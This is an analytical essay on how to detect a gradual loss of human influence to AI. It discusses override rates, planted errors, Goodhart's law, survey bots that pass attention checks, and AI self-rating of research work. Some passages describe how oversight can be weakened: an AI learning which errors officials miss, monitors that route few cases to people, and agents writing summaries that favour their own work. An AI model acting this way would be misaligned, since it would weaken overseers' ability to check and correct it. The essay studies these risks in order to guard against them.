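Both kinds of test interrupt normal work. In the RAND interview, Benjamin Boudreaux proposes monitoring that avoids this by tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. He cares most about the trends, because each decision to delegate may be sensible even if thousands of them together leave no human really deciding anything.

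Override rates are probably the easiest of these to collect and to misread. The table shows three offices in which officials override 20 of every 1,000 recommendations.

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Correct ones overridden | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Office B | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Office C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

All three offices have an override rate of 2%. In the first, the AI is good and officials catch all its errors. In the second, officials miss nine errors in ten, and in the third they make things worse. A falling rate is just as ambiguous, since the AI may have improved or the officials may have stopped checking. If the developer trains the AI on past overrides, the rate may also fall because the AI has learned what officials want, or only which errors they don't notice.

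We can write the override rate as

o = ec + (1 − e)f

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that officials override, and f the share of correct ones they override. One observed number can't determine three unknowns, but planted errors supply c, and a set of recommendations that experts have confirmed as correct supplies f. Then e = (o − f)/(c − f). If the officials at a benefits office override 2% of all recommendations, 15% of planted errors and 1% of correct recommendations, the AI is wrong about 7% of the time. Given the uncertainty in the 15%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 13%. This assumes that officials catch real errors as often as planted ones, which would be false if the planted ones were more obvious.

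Boudreaux's own use of AI suggests another check. He writes down his ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it produces. An office could ask its officials to do the same in a random sample of cases, recording their own decision before they see the AI's. If an official agrees with the AI in 80% of these cases beforehand and in 98% afterwards, seeing the recommendation changed her answer in at least 18% of them. She may have been right to change it, but the office would know that some of her agreement came from the AI.

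Time limits how much control people can have. If an official signs off 240 claims in a four-hour shift, and reading a file properly takes ten minutes, she can have properly read at most 24 of them, or 10%. She could not catch a hidden error in the rest, however skilled or courageous she was. Having enough time would not prove that she had read every file, because she might not use it.

An override rate covers only the decisions the AI handles, so the range of those decisions also matters. An office could keep its rate at 5% while extending the AI from parking permits to housing and child protection, and far more of its decisions would then depend on the AI.

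For areas such as democratic governance and military uses of AI, RAND also recommends considering a minimum number of humans who must take part in a decision. Planted errors would show whether those people review the decisions or just sign off on them.

### Could people take the decisions back?

RAND recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if people began losing influence faster. Restoring it would require keeping the expertise, the knowledge of how the institution works, and the arrangements through which people deliberate.

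A benefits office could turn this into a regular drill by having one of its ten teams, chosen at random, work without AI for two months each year. Experts who didn't know which team had handled a claim would check a sample of decisions. Suppose the team handles 40% of its usual number of claims in the first week and 85% in the eighth, with no more errors than before. The first figure mostly reflects disruption, and the second is a better guide to how much capacity people could recover. A one-day test would have greatly overstated the office's dependence on AI. But even the two-month drill would understate that dependence if the team relied throughout on two employees who were about to retire.

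Deliberation is harder to test. After ten years of approving an AI's draft budget, a town council may still have officials who can write one, but its members may no longer know which groups to consult or how to settle a disagreement among themselves. A realistic drill would require the council to write and vote on an actual budget without AI, for at least one department.

RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. These could give warning before an organisation adopts a model, but a model's effect will also depend on the organisation. The same model might leave officials with much more control if they have ten minutes per case than if they have one.

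### From one office to a society

Tests like these can support conclusions about many organisations if researchers choose the sample well. If a government drew 200 benefits offices at random and planted 100 errors in each, it could estimate quite precisely what share of such errors officials catch nationally. A study of offices that volunteered would be less informative, because those that expect to do badly have little reason to take part. Combining the result with similar tests in courts and hospitals would again require someone to decide how much a missed error in a prison sentence counts compared with one in a parking fine.

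Organisations that could each stop using AI on their own may not be able to stop all at once. If one hospital's doctors can no longer work without AI, the hospital can hire doctors from elsewhere or ask a neighbouring hospital to train them. If every hospital is in the same position, there is nobody left to hire or to do the training. Two hundred organisations could each pass a drill by relying on the same small pool of outside experts, and then fail if they all had to manage without AI in the same month.

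Private companies might also refuse to switch off AI for long enough to learn much, because they would lose customers to competitors who kept it on. Markets and culture often have no overseer to test and no agreement on what counts as an error. A tester could put a fake song into a streaming service's recommendations, but nobody has the job of rejecting it, and listeners who enjoyed it would not have made a mistake.

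Even where an overseer exists, these tests take the organisation's rules as given. Suppose a legislature, on the advice of its own AI, gradually tightens the conditions for benefits until hardly anyone qualifies. An official who rejected every recommendation that broke the new rules would score 100 out of 100, and so would a team that applied them perfectly without AI. The tests would show that people still controlled the office, even if the rules no longer served those who needed its help.

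## How AI and changing standards affect the measuring instruments

Planted errors are a good test partly because somebody outside the office decides what counts as an error. But writing hundreds of realistic errors is tedious, so the tester may soon ask an AI to do it. If the office uses the same model, the model may leave out the kinds of errors it misses in its own work. The office would then score well because the test didn't include the errors it would have missed. A standard that is external when people adopt it can later come to depend on the system they use it to judge.

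### Survey answers that no person gave

Pollsters have long assumed that coherent survey answers come from a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, the political scientist Sean Westwood (2025) used a program he wrote to show that this assumption is no longer safe. One part of the program reads the survey page and enters the answers, imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. The other part is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in the main experiments. It receives an invented identity, including age, education, income and party, and a record of its earlier answers. A prompt of about 500 words instructs it to answer as that person would, but includes no advice on particular questions.

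Westwood gave the program 20 attention checks, such as instructions to choose a particular answer, under each of 300 invented identities. It made 10 errors in these 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for an AI but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. To save time, he generated these answers without the part of the program that imitates a mouse and keyboard. The results therefore show that the answers look human, but not that the whole program would go unnoticed on a commercial survey platform.

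Such programs could make a population look more content than it is. On a scale of "need for chaos", which measures people's desire to tear down the political order, the program averaged 1.14 out of 7 and never endorsed two of the items. Westwood suspects that the model's safety training caused this, and says that a simple edit to the prompt corrected it. The programs can also err in the opposite direction. When he repeated an experiment on support for military strikes, the program correctly inferred the researchers' hypothesis in more than 84% of trials, and its answers fitted that hypothesis better than people's answers had. In a study of lost influence, it might report the loss that the questions seemed designed to find.

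Suppose the share of people who feel they have a say in government falls from 50% to 40% between two surveys. Only people answer the first, but AI agents give a fifth of the answers to the second, and they say yes 90% of the time. The second survey shows 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%, so the decline disappears. If AI agents had given a fifth of the answers to both surveys, the result would have fallen from 58% to 50%, which understates the decline but still shows it. Steady contamination therefore does less harm to a long-running survey than growing contamination.

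Nobody knows how many online survey responses now come from AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that was funded by the survey company Prolific and used its detection tool. The tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In a trial, it had recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. However, the 125 came from only five AI systems, and a program built to avoid detection might evade the tool. Westwood declined to work on the study, noting that Prolific had a financial interest in the outcome and that outsiders could not test the tool.

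Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing isolated checks is much easier than staying undetected in a managed panel, where companies follow each account over time and look for suspicious patterns across accounts. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their objection is good, and Westwood's experiments do not address it. The critics also complain that Westwood withheld his code, but he writes in his draft that the code for generating the answers is available and that he withheld only the scripts that submit them. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* adds that many apparent bots are really people abroad who fill in surveys for money.

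People can also ask a chatbot how to answer survey questions. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), one laboratory's researchers describe studies in which up to 45% of submissions contained answers that AI had evidently helped to write. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that AI may shape what respondents think as well as how they word it. If a woman asks a chatbot how much control she has over AI and copies down its reply, the survey partly measures the chatbot's output, even though a real person submitted the answer.

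Survey companies can check who their respondents are. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025), a vendor's account of its own methods, recommends verifying phone numbers, matching people to public records and checking their location. Westwood suggests recruiting people through randomly chosen home addresses, which probably keeps out most bots, or returning to in-person interviews. Only the interviews show that the person who signed up also chose the answers, but they cost much more.

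### When the raters change

The most widely used measures of democracy rely on experts. The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, asks specialists to rate things like press freedom in each country and combines their ratings statistically. According to Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022, since updated), the average country's electoral democracy score fell from 0.53 in 2012 to 0.48 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1.

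The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned this kind of evidence in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked at objective indicators, which require less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are jailed. These showed little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of the amount of news about democracy in danger. They acknowledged that leaders might have switched to subtler methods that only an expert would notice, but thought the existing evidence did not establish this.

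Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers defended expert ratings in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued mainly that countable indicators cover only part of democracy. A president can take over the television stations and then win an honest count, or spend years weakening the courts before losing an election. They also argued that objective indicators involve judgement too, and that the evidence did not show that V-Dem's experts had generally become more pessimistic.

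Even a very small drift in raters' standards can matter. If experts had become stricter by just under 0.004 points a year, the average would have fallen from 0.53 to 0.48 in 13 years with no change in any country. Drift could also hide a real fall of 0.05 over the same period, if experts came to regard weak parliaments as normal and raised their ratings by the same amount each year.

A uniform drift cannot explain the whole pattern, though. When Our World in Data weights countries by population, the average falls further, from 0.49 to 0.38. If all raters had become stricter to the same degree, the weighted and unweighted averages should have fallen by about the same amount. Experts on large countries may have become stricter than others, since those countries get more press coverage. India alone makes a big difference, because it is no longer classified as a democracy in V-Dem's data, though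 it still is in another dataset, the Lexical Index. By V-Dem's count, the number of people living in democracies fell by 1.7 billion between 2016 and 2025, and India has 1.4 billion people. Even the Lexical Index shows some decline in India, so the disagreement is mainly about how far democracy has declined there.

Researchers can use anchoring vignettes to correct for changing standards. These are short stories about invented people or countries, which raters score on the same scale they use for real ones. Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), where they asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. Chinese respondents claimed more say than Mexicans, who had recently voted out a party that had governed for some seventy years. But Chinese respondents also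 gave higher ratings to invented characters who had very little say. After King and colleagues corrected for this, the Mexicans' ratings were higher.

The correction solves the problem of the moving standard in the earlier satisfaction example, where the reported rating R was the quality of the outcome Q minus the standard S. Let V be the quality of the outcome in a story whose text never changes. People rate the story at V − S, so subtracting this from their rating of their own situation gives

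(Q − S) − (V − S) = Q − V

The standard cancels out. With V at 4, the two histories that looked identical now differ.

| | Own situation (Q − S) | Story (V − S) | Difference (Q − V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (Q = 8, S = 3) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Twenty years later, if nothing changed | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Twenty years later, if both fell by two points | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The method requires people to judge the character by the standard they apply to themselves, and to understand the story as other people do. The second requirement is harder to meet over decades. Suppose the story is about a woman who writes to her council and gets a polite reply. A reader in 2025 may think she has some influence. In 2045, when everyone else's AI sends the council detailed proposals, the same letter may seem hopeless. If readers then treat the story as a 3 instead of a 4, the difference in the last row becomes 3, and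 the method misses half of the real decline.

V-Dem already uses vignettes to compare raters who cover different countries. To detect changes in raters' standards over time, it would have to give the same raters the same vignettes every few years, without letting them look up their old answers or ask an AI.

Even if vignettes settled the dispute about democracy, objective indicators might be a poor measure of how much influence people had lost to AI. Governments could still lose elections regularly while each new government followed the same AI advice as the last, and journalists could write freely about it. Little and Meng's indicators would stay high, and mainly people relying on their own judgement would notice the change.

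### Targets that a signature can meet

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. British officials had relied on a fairly stable relationship between the money supply, incomes and interest rates, which broke down in the early 1970s. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to all kinds of targets, including counts of human decisions.

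The share of major decisions signed by a human is a reasonable measure of human influence as long as nobody has a reason to sign without a proper review. Suppose a company's managers properly review 600 of its 1,000 major decisions each year, spending two hours on each, and leave the rest to AI. They sign only what they have reviewed, so the indicator correctly shows 60%. Then the government requires signatures on 95% of major decisions. The company hires no more managers, so the existing ones still have only 1,200 hours. They can spend 1,000 hours reviewing 500 decisions properly and sign the other 500 after 24 minutes each. The indicator rises to 100%, while the share of decisions they properly review falls from 60% to 50%.

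Nobody in this company has lied or broken the rule. People used to sign a decision as part of reviewing it, but the target gave them a reason to sign without a review.

Companies that use a lot of AI might have little choice but to rely on tools to monitor it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that in August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. That may be sensible, but if a regulator required a signature on each piece of work, most of it would have to be signed by people who hadn't read it.

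The choice of statistic also matters when machines do the checking. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an online monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it takes effect. A second system later flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these go to people. A target for the share of actions under oversight would already be fully met, although people see only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. Anthropic published both figures, but a company required to report only the first would have no reason to volunteer the second.

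A target is harder to game if faking a good result takes as much effort as achieving one. Planted errors are harder to game than signatures, because a manager who signs everything fails the test. But companies could train their staff to recognise the test cases, so the auditor would have to keep changing them. Governments could also use some measures only for research, with no penalties attached, which would make those measures more reliable but less useful for holding companies to account.

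### When an AI company uses its own AI to rate itself

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced a prototype index of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

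Mint reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based the figures on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings.

This saves a lot of labour, since people could hardly read so many records. But AI is then both the subject of the measurement and the instrument. It may also supply some of the evidence, because Wilmers and colleagues describe agents taking part in Slack conversations. If an agent writes the summary of a project, it might give more space to its own work than to a researcher's remark that changed the project's direction. A rater who relied on that summary would then rate AI as having led the project.

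The boundary between collaborating and leading is also vague. A researcher who gives a general instruction and then makes six corrections could be described as either supervising the work or directing it. In August, at least 64% of the work involved close collaboration but fell below the "leads" level, so a slightly more generous rater could have rated many of those tasks as "leads". A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is large enough that AI's role has probably grown, but the 26% figure could be far off.

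Anthropic could check whether the rater has changed by keeping a fixed sample of records from February and having each new model rate them again. If the new model rates 10% of that work as led by Claude, and the old one rated 1%, the nine-point difference comes from the change of rater. The old records would serve the same purpose as an anchoring vignette. Because Anthropic's models might all share a bias, several people from outside the company could also rate a sample without seeing the model's answers.

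Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic thinks other companies could reproduce the index and have third parties validate it. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to internal data so they can monitor such metrics.

In an earlier arrangement, the nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded development was about twice as fast as a year before. This doesn't confirm the 26%, which measures how much work Claude leads, but it is evidence from people who do not work for the company.

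Readers cannot check most of it, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, and it would apply to many measurements of AI companies. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes little use of Anthropic's data because he finds it less detailed than OpenAI's. Anyone with ice could check a thermometer, but the public has to trust the few people the company lets in to check this evidence.

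### Could people just ask an AI?

The best objection to the measurement problem is that people may not need any of these instruments, because a good enough AI could tell them when they were losing influence. Greenblatt makes this objection, expecting people with aligned AI to ask for its advice, and Davidson also counts on help from powerful AI.

The objection has considerable merit. Many of the difficulties so far come from a shortage of labour, and an AI adviser could read every case file in a city, interview every resident, and work out what might have happened if they had asked for something else. It also might not need a single scale of influence. If a woman asks whether she could still withdraw her savings from an AI-run pension fund, her question can be answered without one.

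Whether she should believe the adviser depends partly on whether anyone can test it. Researchers could build a simulated town, secretly change one rule so that residents' votes no longer affect the budget, and see whether the adviser detects the change from the town's records. After a few hundred such tests, they would know how often it catches such changes and how often it raises a false alarm.

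False alarms could be a bigger problem than they seem. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed arrangements would seriously reduce people's influence. An adviser that catches 90% of these but also objects to 20% of the 90 harmless ones would give 9 correct warnings and 18 false ones. Two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong, and people might reasonably start to ignore all of them.

The simulated towns would not test losses that the researchers have not thought of, or show how the adviser judges a whole society over thirty years. Asking a second adviser helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two advisers each miss 20% of losses, they will both miss only 4% of losses when their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% when they learned from the same data and make the same mistakes. People may not be good at catching what the advisers miss. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, listed in *A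 gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026), people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people with none.

Greenblatt could reply that people already trust doctors whose advice they cannot check, and that he is assuming the AI is aligned. If developers had good evidence that an adviser was honest wherever they could test it, it would be reasonable to trust it where they could not. But an honest adviser still needs a standard for judging a person's situation. A man's present wants may have adapted to his having little influence, but he may also have good reasons for no longer wanting what he wanted twenty years ago. The adviser's most honest answer might be to judge his situation by both his present and his past wants and explain why the results differ. He would learn from this, but he would have to choose the standard himself. So an adviser is likely to be much better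 at spotting total disempowerment, Greenblatt's example, than at telling people whether a slow change has gone too far.

People may also be unable to act on a correct warning. Suppose two firms each earn $10 million a year with people in charge of purchasing. If only one hands purchasing over to AI, it earns $13 million and the other earns $4 million. If both do, they earn $7 million each. An honest adviser would warn each owner that both will lose control and money if both automate, but would also have to say that each firm earns more by automating, whatever the other does. Both owners may therefore automate even if they fully understand the danger.

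David Duvenaud expects governments to be in a similar position. In his interview with Wiblin, he predicts that politicians will promise to keep humans in the loop, but that competition will leave them without workable policies, so voters "just won't be able to vote for their policy preferences". He points out that the English aristocrats who lost out to entrepreneurs could also see what was happening.

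Greenblatt's best answer is that AI could also make agreements easier. The two owners' advisers could draft a contract in an afternoon and monitor whether both sides kept it. That might work for two firms, if competition law allowed it, but an agreement among thousands of firms and dozens of governments would need somebody to enforce it. Anthropic says it would expect its measurements to shift if companies coordinated on the pace of development. During METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to slow down, while his company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is only weak evidence that warnings do not work, because most of that year had passed before he made the call, and he was asking for a joint slowdown rather than promising to slow down alone.

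Duvenaud wants people to use language models to build better institutions for forecasting and coordination, but says these institutions have to be reliable before people lose their actual power. An AI adviser would therefore have to warn people early, when there is the least evidence for the warning and a false alarm is hardest to rule out.

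## How a decline in human influence could go unnoticed

A town council might ask an AI to sort its mail. The next year the AI drafts the replies, and the year after that it decides which letters a councillor needs to see. Each change saves staff time and gets residents a faster answer. After ten such changes, residents may have much less influence over the council, although none of the changes looked like a loss at the time. In the RAND interview, Benjamin Boudreaux says losing control might even feel like a relief, because decisions would seem to get easier.

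If the council evaluated each change separately, it could easily miss the decline in residents' influence. Suppose it receives 400 proposals from residents a year and normally adopts 40% of them. Chance alone will typically move that share by two or three points, so nobody could detect a change that lowers it by one point. Ten such changes would lower it to 30%, which is too large a drop to be due to chance, but only someone who compared the last year with the first would see it.

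*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how such steps might build on each other in a future where AI can do nearly all intellectual work. Once AI systems allocate resources, human deliberation looks like a wasteful delay, so institutions cut it. People then get worse at deliberating, and the paper concludes that they eventually can't contest decisions at all, which makes the loss irreversible. The early steps are easier to believe than the last ones, because councillors who have forgotten how to write a budget can still refuse to pass one, though they may not know what to ask for instead.

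### Prosperity and familiar institutions

Rising incomes can hide a loss of relative influence, which can happen simply because people's spending grows more slowly than the total. If people start with 90% of all spending, and their spending grows by 3% a year while the total grows by 10%, then after 20 years they spend 81% more than they did at the start, but only 24% of the total. Their smaller share matters for things in fixed supply, such as city land or voters' attention before an election, because people have to outbid AI systems for them. It may not matter much for bread or shoes, since factories can make more.

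Political institutions can also look much the same after they have lost most of their power. Romans still had consuls more than 500 years after Augustus became their first emperor. The historian Tacitus wrote that under Augustus the offices kept their old names, and that few people were left who had seen the republic. Tacitus himself noticed the difference, so familiar institutions don't hide a loss of power from everyone. But this change was easier to notice because Augustus had come to power by winning a civil war. If a parliament gradually came to approve whatever its AI systems drafted, historians might not find any date on which it lost its power.

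Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts that a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Two ministries can likewise have the same minister, staff and procedures, even though people make the decisions in one and only sign an AI's decisions in the other. Planting errors in the ministries' work and seeing whether staff catch them would help to distinguish the two, but a ministry, unlike a missile, can refuse to be tested.

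### How a loss moves from one system to another

In the redistribution example from *Gradual Disempowerment*, household income might fall from 100 to 80 as AI takes people's jobs, then return to 100 once the government starts paying them. Economists could truthfully report that the policy worked.

The government now depends on a few AI-run firms for much of its revenue. If citizens and firms disagree about the tax rate, the firms can threaten to leave, but citizens can't put pressure on the government by threatening to stop working. Their loss of influence in the economy has therefore reduced their influence over the state.

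Dependence on the state doesn't always make people politically weak, however. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on public money and still have a lot of political influence, because they vote in large numbers. Their example suggests that people can depend on state payments and keep their influence as long as elections still determine policy. It is weaker evidence about a country where nearly everyone depends on the payments, because today's pensioners live among workers who pay taxes, could strike, and expect to become pensioners themselves.

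Losses in different systems can also reinforce each other. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes culture and politics, while changes in culture alter how people vote and what they buy. A small illustrative model shows why this would be hard to detect early on. Suppose people lose one point of influence a year over the economy and one point over the state, and that each system also loses a further tenth of whatever the other has lost so far. After *t* years the loss in each system is

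L = 10 × (1.1^t − 1)

After three years the loss is 3.3 points, compared with 3 if the systems did not affect each other, and no existing measure of influence could detect the difference. After 20 years the loss is 57 points, compared with 20. The figure of a tenth is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. If it were a hundredth, the loss after 20 years would be only about 22 points.

### An alarm that never sounds

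The choice of reference can determine whether anyone notices a steady decline. For example, human influence might stay at 100 for many years and then start to fall by 3% a year. An alarm sounds when influence is at least 10 points below the reference. One group of analysts uses a fixed reference of 100, and another uses the average of the previous five years.

| Year | Influence | Points below 100 | Points below the average of the previous five years |
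|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 88.5 | 11.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 85.9 | 14.1 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 73.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
| 23 | 49.6 | 50.4 | 4.8 |

The fixed reference triggers the alarm in year 4, but the moving reference never does, even though people have lost half their influence by year 23. The gap between current influence and the moving reference peaks at about 8.3 points in year 5, then shrinks because each 3% decline removes fewer points as influence falls. Analysts using the moving reference might even report that the situation was improving.

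Expressing the gap as a percentage would not help much, since it settles at about 8.8%, below an alarm threshold of 10%. But the moving reference would trigger the alarm in year 4 if influence fell by 4% a year, or in year 5 if it fell by the original 3% and analysts averaged the previous ten years. So a moving reference can detect a decline, but only if it covers enough past years for the speed of the change, which nobody knows beforehand.

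Analysts would have good reasons to choose a moving reference. Old data become harder to compare with new data, and people can answer survey questions about how the past five years have gone for them but not about a time before they were born. People may also adopt a moving reference unintentionally if their preferences adapt to what is available. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem, which he called "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal, so stocks can shrink for a century while each generation notices only the decline during its own careers.

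The illustration assumes that analysts can measure influence exactly, but measurement errors could cause false alarms even with a fixed reference. If each annual reading had a typical random error (a standard deviation) of 5 points and there were no decline, the alarm would have about a 2% chance of sounding in any given year and a 37% chance of sounding at least once in 20 years. Lowering the threshold to 5 points would give earlier warnings but cause about one false alarm every six years.

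### Detecting the decline in time

A warning is useful only if people can still act on it. Sienicki and Sienicki say that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. They therefore distinguish how much influence people have today from the probability that they will lose it permanently. People could have considerable influence now and still be at high risk of losing it permanently, for example if officials still make most decisions but nobody is training their successors.

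In the drift example, suppose that people can reverse the decline only while their influence is at least 70, and that organising a response takes five years. Influence falls below 70 in year 12, so the alarm has to sound by year 6. An alarm set at 10 points below 100 sounds in year 4, leaving two years to debate whether the decline is real. An alarm set at 20 points below would give fewer false alarms, but it sounds in year 8, too late to reverse the decline.

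Nobody knows where the point of no return is, if there is one, and it may differ greatly between institutions. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, points out in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* that people who stop practising a skill come to rely on the system that replaced it, so if something goes wrong there may be no human who can fix it. A restaurant could probably recover within weeks by hiring another cook, but an air traffic control service might need years to train new staff.

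Going back to the earlier level of AI use might also not be enough. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper about how problems accumulate in science until its institutions fail, calls this hysteresis, meaning that recovery requires reversing the conditions well past the point where the system collapsed. For instance, a tax office might lose the ability to work without AI once AI handles 80% of its cases. Cutting the share to 75% would not restore that ability if new staff need to handle half of all cases themselves to learn the job.

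### Early-warning statistics and their limits

Ecologists have tried to predict sudden collapses without knowing in advance where the tipping point is. They look for critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches that point. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances as an Indicator for Loss of Ecosystem Resilience* explains that this follows mathematically for a broad class of tipping points. The system behaves like a ball in a bowl that is slowly becoming flatter. The ball stays near the middle, but it takes longer to roll back after each push.

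A simple model shows what researchers look for in the data. Let x be how far some quantity, such as the amount of algae in a lake, is from its normal level in a given year. Then

next year's x = a × this year's x + a random shock

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after a year. If *a* is 0.5, a disturbance of 10 points shrinks to about 1.3 points after three years. If *a* is 0.9, about 7.3 points remain. Researchers can estimate *a* from autocorrelation, which is how similar each year is to the one before. The fluctuations also get larger as *a* rises, because their variance is proportional to 1/(1 − a²), which roughly quadruples when *a* goes from 0.5 to 0.9. Rising autocorrelation and variance are therefore the usual warning signs.

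*Illusions of Criticality* (2024) notes that researchers use these signals for socioeconomic systems as well as for ecosystems and the climate. RAND warns that people may be unable to recover their role in decisions once it has shrunk past some threshold, but the signals could miss the approach to it. They detect a change in how quickly a system recovers, and a smooth decline need not involve one. In the drift example, influence falls by 3% a year whatever the value of *a*. If *a* stays at 0.5, influence returns to its trend after a fluctuation as quickly in year 23 as in year 1, so the test finds nothing unusual.

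The statistics depend on a kind of tipping point called a bifurcation, at which a small change in conditions makes a stable state disappear or become unstable. For this reason, *Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated noise* criticises claims that the signals are universal. Outside those cases, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, report that some systems shift suddenly without slowing down first, and that slowing down can also occur without a sudden shift. A single large shock can also push a system into a different state, or conditions can change too quickly for a trend to appear, as *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) points out. Replacing half of a government's officials with AI in one year might be an example of such a rapid change.

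Early warning signals may come too late even when there is a bifurcation. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses systems in which some parts change quickly and others slowly. The fast parts can dominate the data and hide that the slow parts are weakening until shortly before the tipping point. In a society, opinion polls might recover from each scandal within weeks while the number of people who know how to run a ministry without AI declines over decades. An analyst who studied only the polls would conclude that the society was resilient.

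False alarms are common too. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs but never tip. *Below the Surface* also acknowledges high false-alarm rates and frequent failures on real data, and adds that studying a social system can change it. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a failed attempt to predict the collapse of honey bee colonies, even though researchers don't have this last problem with bees.

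Social data are usually much scarcer than temperature readings. With 20 annual observations, an estimate of *a* near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.19. If *a* rose from 0.5 in one 20-year period to 0.7 in the next, the increase would be smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 0.25. Researchers with 40 years of data therefore couldn't tell whether the system had slowed down.

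Measuring recovery directly seems more promising. When a government agency mistakenly adopts a rule that harms many people, researchers could record how long the agency takes to correct it after the first complaints. If similar mistakes took four months to correct in 2026 and eleven months in 2034, people would probably be losing their ability to correct the agency, whether or not it was near a tipping point. This comparison would only work for mistakes that somebody had discovered and that were similarly obvious and costly to fix.

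### People are already noticing

The decline is unlikely to go completely unnoticed, because people are already discussing it. CBS News covered gradual disempowerment in October 2026 and quoted Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks what AI-driven robots can do, as calling it his top worry. In the polls described earlier, most Americans saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make decisions without AI. About 30,000 people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems.

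In Social Europe's *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, the economist Dani Rodrik gives an unusually clear account of noticing such a decline. He had found comfort in the idea that AI would do the analysis while judgement, taste and imagination remained human. Then his chatbot kept suggesting better ways to frame his questions before he had thought of them. When he asked it for policy options on a shortage of care workers, it also worked out, unasked, a political strategy for selling those options.

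This evidence counts against the idea that people would drift into disempowerment without protest, but it doesn't show that they could tell how far their influence had declined. The residents of a town can worry and protest about lead in their water for years and still not know whether the level rose last month. Rodrik could see how his views had changed because he remembered his earlier ones, but a student who starts university in 2035 may never have believed that imagination was a human speciality, and so would have no such belief to give up.

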